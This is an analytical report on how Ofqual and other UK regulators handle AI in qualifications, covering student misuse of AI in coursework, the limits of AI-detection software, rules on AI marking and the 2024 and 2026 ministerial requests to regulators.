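An awarding organisation should start by working out how vulnerable each assessment is to misuse of AI. An essay that students write at home over three months and that counts for 20% of an A level is vulnerable because AI can easily produce long written answers, students have plenty of time and no supervision, and the result affects university places. A ten-minute live performance carries much less risk. Low-stakes assessments can still be vulnerable, because students may think that using AI hardly matters when little depends on the result.

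The awarding organisation then has to choose steps in proportion to the risk. For the essay, it could:

- tie the question to a particular set of documents, so that a general answer from a chatbot would score badly
- have students sign a statement before they start, confirming that they understand the rules
- require some of the writing to take place under supervision or without internet access
- train teachers and moderators to recognise suspicious work and investigate it

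Each step has a drawback. Ofqual warns that a very specific task may make other kinds of malpractice more likely, and that students without internet access cannot show the full range of their research skills. Moderators who spend their time looking for AI may do the rest of their job less well. If one school enforces a rule and another ignores it, the rule could be unfair to students at the stricter school.

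If no effective or proportionate step exists, the awarding organisation may need to remove or replace the assessment, where the rules allow it. An exam board may therefore conclude that A level coursework is insecure but not be free to drop it.

The note creates no new duties because advice notes sit outside Ofqual's legal framework of conditions and statutory guidance, so an awarding organisation can breach Condition A8 but not the note itself. The practical effect could still be considerable, since what counts as a reasonable step depends on what students can do with AI. An awarding organisation that relied in 2026 on precautions it had designed in 2022 would have trouble arguing that it had taken every reasonable step, even though the wording of the condition was the same.

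### Why detection software is not proof

Exam boards already use AI detection software, but Ofqual advises them to treat the software's results as evidence and never as the only basis for a decision. The software can miss AI text and flag honest work.

Suppose AI wrote 50 of the 1,000 essays that students submitted. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags only 2% of honest ones would flag 40 AI essays and 19 of the 950 honest ones. Almost a third of the accused students would be innocent, and ten who had cheated would go undetected. These error rates are invented, and real ones depend on the software, the AI model and how much the student has edited the text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

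A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) tells school leaders that a teacher with suspicions should ask the student to explain their thinking and how they produced the work. If concerns remain, the school should follow its malpractice procedures. If a student cannot explain the argument of their own essay, that is better evidence than a percentage from a detector, though a nervous student could also do badly in such a conversation.

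### From tighter checks to new assessments

Bauckham first pressed the exam boards for tighter checks. In his *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (3 March 2026), he acknowledged that the number of detected AI cases was "relatively low" but said teachers and others were significantly concerned about the real extent of misuse. He asked for immediate steps to raise awareness and to deter, detect and prevent misuse, including a more rigorous process for students and teachers to confirm that work was genuine. He wanted replies by the end of March and expected exam boards to make full use of their sanctions.

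To show how severe the penalties could be, he cited 1,125 cases in 2025 in which students "lost the entirety of a GCSE or A level". That figure covers every type of malpractice, and phones account for far more of it than AI. His description also appears to overstate the penalty, because the same category in Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) includes students who lost only a unit or component. About a fifth of plagiarism cases (fewer than 30, including those that didn't involve AI) ended this way in 2025. Warnings and loss of marks were both more common.

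By April Bauckham was considering measures beyond better checks. While evaluating the exam boards' replies, he told Booth of Schools Week that scrapping extended writing coursework was "never off the table". Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that in July Bauckham planned to announce "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications.

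He went further on 18 November, in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026). He wrote that it was "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, was entirely the student's own. He said Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications (language, literature, and the combined course), and would also consider other subjects where the risk called for action.

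This is a substantial change from 2024, when Ofqual relied on guidance, compliance questions and better reporting, and mentioned longer-term interventions only in general terms. The reasoning has also changed. A low number of proven cases is reassuring only if the exam boards can catch most of the cheating, and Bauckham argued in November that nobody could reliably tell who wrote the work. However, he did not estimate how many students misuse AI, and an estimate would help people judge whether the changes are proportionate.

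The change is also limited so far to four A levels, in which extended writing coursework makes up about 20% of the qualification. Bauckham stressed that not all coursework is inherently vulnerable. He did not say whether Ofqual would abolish the essays, move them into supervised sessions or replace them with something else. Ofqual opened a consultation on 30 November, but Ofqual (2026) describes it as covering GCSEs for teaching from September 2029. Ofqual had apparently not published its A level proposals by early December.

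### The case for keeping coursework

JCQ describes coursework as a chance for students to show skills that exams cannot assess. A history student with several weeks can choose sources, discover that a first argument doesn't work and rewrite the essay. In an exam, the same student has perhaps an hour and works mostly from memory. If A level history used only exams, its grades would be more secure but would lose some validity, because they would show less about whether a student could do research. Keeping coursework also means losing some validity, because the grades are less secure.

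A writer in Tes argues that large language models have "effectively killed off independent written coursework", and that students who use them avoid the thinking that coursework is supposed to require. The second point weakens the case for leaving coursework essays as they are, since students learn little from research a chatbot has done.

But both objections apply mainly to unsupervised work. In Schools Week's *AI should be the making of coursework, not its breaking*, a film studies teacher defends coursework that students complete in stages. The exam board OCR requires direct supervision in the subject, and teachers monitor the main stages of production and confirm that the work is genuine. Something similar might work for history and English, where students could research freely but write in class and answer questions about their drafts.

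Supervised writing would preserve more of what coursework tests than a new exam would, though it would take up lessons and teachers' time. It would not be completely secure, because a student could memorise a plan, or even whole paragraphs, that AI had written the night before. Asking students about their drafts would help, but ten minutes each for 25 students would take more than four hours.

AI is also a growing problem in exams. In the November letter, Bauckham raised concerns about wearable devices that increasingly include AI, and told awarding organisations to have training ready for invigilators and other relevant staff by summer 2027. In 2024 Ofqual considered exams safer because the rules kept AI out of the exam room, but invigilators can enforce those rules only against devices they can recognise.

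## How other regulators answered, and the second request in 2026

On 1 May 2024 the UK government published a list of answers from 13 regulators. Ofqual was one of two education regulators on the list, along with Ofsted, which inspects schools, colleges and children's social care in England. Some of the others regulate a single industry, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Others apply one body of law across the economy, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination.

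An exam board that uses AI may have to deal with several of these regulators. If its software gave unfairly low marks to one ethnic group, that could break both equality law and Ofqual's condition on bias. If the board had trained the software on students' essays, data protection law could apply too. Ofqual wrote in 2024 that it worked closely with other regulators, but it did not say which of them would lead in a case like this.

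### Three answers to the same request

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, answered on 22 April 2024, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Ofsted and Ofqual both answered two days later.

| Question | Ofqual | Ofsted | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it apply the five principles? | Links them to its own five objectives | Turns each into expectations, for itself and for schools and other providers | Matches each to existing financial rules |
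| Does it rule out any use of AI? | Yes, AI as sole marker; AI as sole remote invigilator is "unlikely" to comply | No named use, but people must make the decisions | Its rules do not usually require or ban particular technologies |
| What does it disclose about its own skills? | No staffing, budget or skills assessment | Plans to develop inspectors' knowledge of AI, but no staffing figures | Recruitment of more than 75 data scientists |
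| What does it promise next? | Six continuing activities, without dates | To follow research, learn from providers and train inspectors | A third survey of machine learning in finance, with the Bank of England |

Ofsted (2024) gave the most practical account of the principles. Under the contestability principle, it expects schools to let staff overrule AI suggestions, and to respond to complaints where AI may have caused an error that harmed someone. Ofqual wrote nothing equivalent for a student who suspects that AI affected a mark. Ofsted also read the safety principle more broadly than Ofqual did, including under it the work of finding and correcting "bias or error".

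Suppose a college uses a chatbot to mark practice essays, and the chatbot keeps telling students that correct answers are wrong. The marks don't count towards a qualification, so Ofqual's ban on sole AI marking does not apply. Ofsted does not inspect the quality of AI tools, but it could consider the chatbot's effect on students' education, and it holds the college's leaders responsible for that effect. If the same chatbot marked coursework that counted, the college would also have to answer to the awarding organisation.

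Ofsted already used AI to help decide which "good" schools should get a full graded inspection, so it had a reason to apply the principles to itself. Booth's *Ofsted to explore how AI can help it make ‘better decisions’* treated Ofsted's use of AI as the main news and Ofqual's paper as secondary. Ofsted now publishes separate guidance on its own use of AI and on how it looks at AI during inspections. Ofqual did not say in 2024 whether it used AI in its own work.

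The two education regulators defined AI differently. Ofsted used the term for algorithm-based technologies that solve complex tasks by doing what "previously required human thinking alone". Ofqual's 2020 grading model arguably fits that definition, because it did part of a job that examiners normally do, but it probably doesn't fit Ofqual's own. A college that reads both papers could reasonably be unsure whether a statistical tool for predicting grades is AI.

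### Rules about outcomes and rules about methods

The FCA's *AI Update* lists existing rules relevant to each principle. For safety, these include general duties to act with skill and care and to manage risks, and detailed rules on data security, outsourcing and keeping services running.

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen payments for fraud, and the system fails and blocks every payment. If payments are one of the bank's "important business services", the bank has to keep the disruption within a tolerable limit, even in a severe but plausible scenario. The same rule applies whether or not the failed system uses AI.

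Ofqual could have written a similar list. Condition D1, which covers validity, reliability and bias, and Condition A8, which covers malpractice, both bear directly on AI. But Ofqual cited no conditions by number in the 2024 paper. The annex relates validity to transparency, but an exam board could not use it to find which rule to check before buying software.

The FCA also considered the risk of many firms depending on the same AI model. It noted that a proposed regime for critical suppliers could cover AI companies if the Treasury designated them. Ofqual did not discuss this risk, though it could also arise in exams. If all four GCSE exam boards used one company's model, an update that made it mark short essays more harshly would affect all four at once, whereas a harsh human examiner affects only the scripts they mark. Comparing one board's results with another's would not reveal the error.

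The two regulators differ most over banning technologies. The FCA regulates outcomes, so a firm can generally choose its own methods as long as it manages the risks. A regulator that took this approach to marking might require marks to be as accurate and fair as a trained examiner's, and software that met the standard could mark alone. Ofqual also sets standards for outcomes, but it requires marking to involve human judgement.

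An outcome rule copes better with new technology, because the regulator doesn't have to rewrite it whenever the software improves. But it works only if someone can measure the outcome. A bank can often check its model's predictions against whether customers repaid their loans. An exam board can check an essay mark only against the judgement of other examiners. This is a decent argument for regulating the method in essay subjects, but a much weaker one for short factual answers, where examiners can agree in advance on what earns a mark.

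### What outsiders and ministers made of the answers

Samantha Paul, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, gave the FCA's answer a C+, according to Law360's *UK FCA's soft-touch AI oversight* (2024). Paul thought it was a solid start but said the FCA had not explained how the government's principles translate into existing rules.

The FCA went through the principles and cited rules for them, so that judgement seems harsh, but the FCA itself described its mapping as high-level and incomplete. A bank can use the list to find the relevant rules, but not to work out how much testing of a lending model counts as "due skill, care and diligence".

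By the same standard, Ofqual's annex would rate below the FCA's list because the annex mentions no specific rules. Ofqual did better on particular uses. It told exam boards clearly that software could not be the sole marker, which is more useful than a list of relevant provisions.

Ministers had also asked regulators to compare their AI skills with what they thought they needed. The FCA's figure of 75 data scientists doesn't provide that comparison, because it doesn't show how many of them work on supervising firms' AI or how many more the FCA needs. Some may work on the FCA's own systems, such as those it uses to find scam websites. Still, the figure gives readers some specific information. Ofqual, a much smaller regulator, could not have matched it, but could have reported that it had, say, three specialists and needed five.

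The government called transparency about capabilities and plans "critical" for confidence in its approach, and had announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. An equal split among the 13 regulators would have given each about £770,000. The money would be hard to spend well without knowing which skills each regulator lacked. On the page that collected the answers, however, the government thanked all the regulators for their prompt replies and pointed out no gaps.

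### The letter of January 2026

The second request came from the Labour government, which had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. On 28 January 2026, Science Secretary Liz Kendall and Business Secretary Peter Kyle sent a template letter to 19 regulators, including Ofqual. *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026) asked them to help bring AI into their sectors safely.

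They asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026, and then to report every year on how its approach had enabled innovation and growth. The plan was to set out steps such as:

- guidance on how existing rules apply to AI
- approval processes that suit AI products whose makers keep updating them
- anonymised or synthetic data that developers could use
- "sandboxes", or controlled settings for trying out new products, where uncertainty about the rules holds back innovation

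The 2024 request was mostly about whether regulators understood AI and could control it. Ministers wanted an analysis of risks, an account of skills and a description of work on the five principles. In the 2026 request, Kendall and Kyle opened with economic growth and asked regulators to remove "unnecessary barriers". They wrote that adoption relies on people's confidence that AI is safe, but they did not ask for a risk analysis or about skills, and did not mention the principles or the white paper.

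Whether Ofqual's ban on sole AI marking is such a barrier depends on what "unnecessary" means. A technology company might say that the ban stops it from selling a product that works. Ofqual could reply that students would trust AI less if it were used in exams too early and got grades wrong. The letter supports both positions, so it did not require Ofqual to relax the rule.

Of the four suggested steps, guidance is the easiest to apply to exams. Ofqual had already published its working paper on marking and was about to publish its advice note on malpractice.

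Products that change after approval are a harder problem. Ofqual approves awarding organisations and some qualifications, not marking software, but an exam board would face the same problem. Suppose a board tests a model on 5,000 old scripts in March, the supplier updates it in May, and the board uses it to check marking in June. The board has not tested the version it is using. It would have to keep using the version it tested or repeat the test, and Ofqual could say in guidance which it expects.

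Developers need large numbers of marked answers, which the exam boards hold. Removing names from essays may not make them anonymous, because a student who writes about a parent's illness or a local accident could still be recognisable. Synthetic essays avoid that problem but may lack the odd mistakes that real 16-year-olds make, which a marking system has to handle.

Sandboxes may be less necessary in exams than in finance. An exam board can run software on last year's scripts and compare its marks with the examiners' without breaking the ban, because no student's result depends on the software. Ofqual's innovation service already gives feedback on how an idea fits the rules. A sandbox would be most useful for trials that had to affect real students, such as letting AI supervise a low-stakes online test alone. Ofqual would then have to decide what happened to a student whom the software wrongly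 flagged for cheating.

### What is known of the July 2026 update

Ofqual published its update on 16 July 2026, more than six weeks after the end of May. It had published its 2024 paper six days early.

In the summary on the update's web page, Ofqual sets out three aims:

- to help the sector innovate and grow through safe uses of AI
- to keep its own rules proportionate, transparent and effective
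- to go on managing the risks that AI poses to qualifications

The first two aims closely follow the January letter, in which Kendall and Kyle asked regulators to enable safe innovation and act "proportionately and transparently". The third is closer to Ofqual's position in 2024, and Ofqual also kept its five objectives from that year.

According to Ofqual's notice, the update has two parts, one on how awarding organisations may use AI and one on how students' use of it affects assessment. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reposted the notice in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* and invited readers to contribute to a collective response. Ofqual had covered both subjects in 2024 but began with student malpractice, whereas the notice begins with awarding organisations.

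RM identifies three areas relevant to awarding organisations' use of AI: marking assessments, delivering them (including invigilation) and designing them. Design includes using AI to write questions and the accompanying source material. In 2024 Ofqual mentioned design only in general terms and made no ruling on it. An exam board that asks a chatbot for 40 chemistry questions has to check that they are correct, suitably difficult and not copied from a textbook. It also has to keep them secret, which could be hard if staff paste draft questions into a public chatbot.

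### Whether the approach "remains the same"

Ofqual states in the notice that its regulatory approach "remains the same". The two versions of the web summary suggest that its emphasis has changed:

| | April 2024 summary | July 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI matters | Generative AI became widely accessible in 2023 | AI is developing rapidly and becoming more accessible |
| Benefits it names | Support for high-quality assessment | Support for assessment, efficiency, productivity, innovation and growth |
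| Risks it names | AI in coursework | None specifically |
| The white paper | Ofqual explains how its objectives connect to the principles | No mention |
| Ministers who asked | Education and Science Secretaries | Education, Science and Business Secretaries |

Ofqual's objectives have the same names in both versions, and the summary shows no sign of a looser rule on marking. In January 2026 Ofqual still maintained that AI could not be the sole marker. RM wrote that some countries wanted to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements would allow, and it did not think the update allowed AI-only invigilation either. RM sells both marking and invigilation, so it would have had good reason to announce looser rules.

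Economic growth is the clearest addition. Ofqual did not list it as an aim of its AI work in 2024, when it gave priority to stability. Growth was already a concern for the regulator, however. *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026) explains that Ofqual already has duties to consider how its work affects economic growth and the desirability of facilitating innovation.

The summary doesn't mention coursework, which is odd because Ofqual was becoming more worried about it. Ofqual had issued its advice note on AI malpractice in April, and in November it announced plans to change coursework in four A levels. The second of the update's two parts does cover coursework. Ofqual probably wrote the summary with the January letter in mind, in which ministers had asked about innovation.

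The white paper may be missing from the short summary for a similar reason. It was the previous government's policy, and Kendall and Kyle did not ask about it. The update itself could still include an annex linking the objectives to the principles. Dropping the annex would not change any exam board's obligations, because the principles never had legal force, but it would make it harder to check whether Ofqual still considers contestability, the principle it said least about in 2024.

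The precautionary principle matters more, but it does not appear in either version of the summary. In 2024 it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use AI in the most critical processes. An aim of enabling innovation could shift some of that burden to Ofqual, which would have to justify restricting a use of AI. "Proportionate" regulation is compatible with either approach. The best test of Ofqual's approach will be how it responds to an awarding organisation that has good evidence for a use of AI Ofqual discouraged in 2024.

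The e-Assessment Association and RM both took the update as a sign that the debate was no longer about whether AI has a place in assessment. Their reading exaggerates the change, since Ofqual had already accepted in 2024 that AI could complement human marking and check its quality.

Separately from the AI paper, Ofqual added a "Principles Condition" to its rules in 2025 to 2026. It sets out the expectations behind the rules and is meant to give clarity in new or ambiguous situations. The condition is not specific to AI, but an awarding organisation might need it when using AI to write exam questions, for example.

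### Measuring progress

Kendall and Kyle wanted the annual reports to cover actions, outcomes and lessons learned, with "transparent metrics". Regulators could use their existing reports for this. Ofqual's efficiency report, published a week before the update, is an obvious candidate, though Ofqual did not present it as a reply to the letter.

In the report, Ofqual says it asked awarding organisations whether regulation was a barrier to innovative uses of AI, but it does not give their answers. If most of them had named the ban on sole AI marking, that would be a reason to review the rule, but changing it would achieve little if most had named cost or a lack of good software.

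In the same report, Ofqual estimates that a change to apprenticeship approvals cut one type of request by 60%, and it plans to reduce its data collections by 22%. It gives no figures for AI, and the report's plans for 2026 to 2027 do not mention AI. Ofqual could start by publishing how many AI proposals its innovation service receives, how long it takes to respond and how many go ahead.

Those numbers could be misread. If Ofqual advised against a marking system because it undermarked students who speak English as a second language, the count of AI projects would fall by one, even though the advice had protected those students. A report that measured only adoption would record this as a failure. Ofqual would also have to publish why proposals did not go ahead, which it could do without naming the companies involved.
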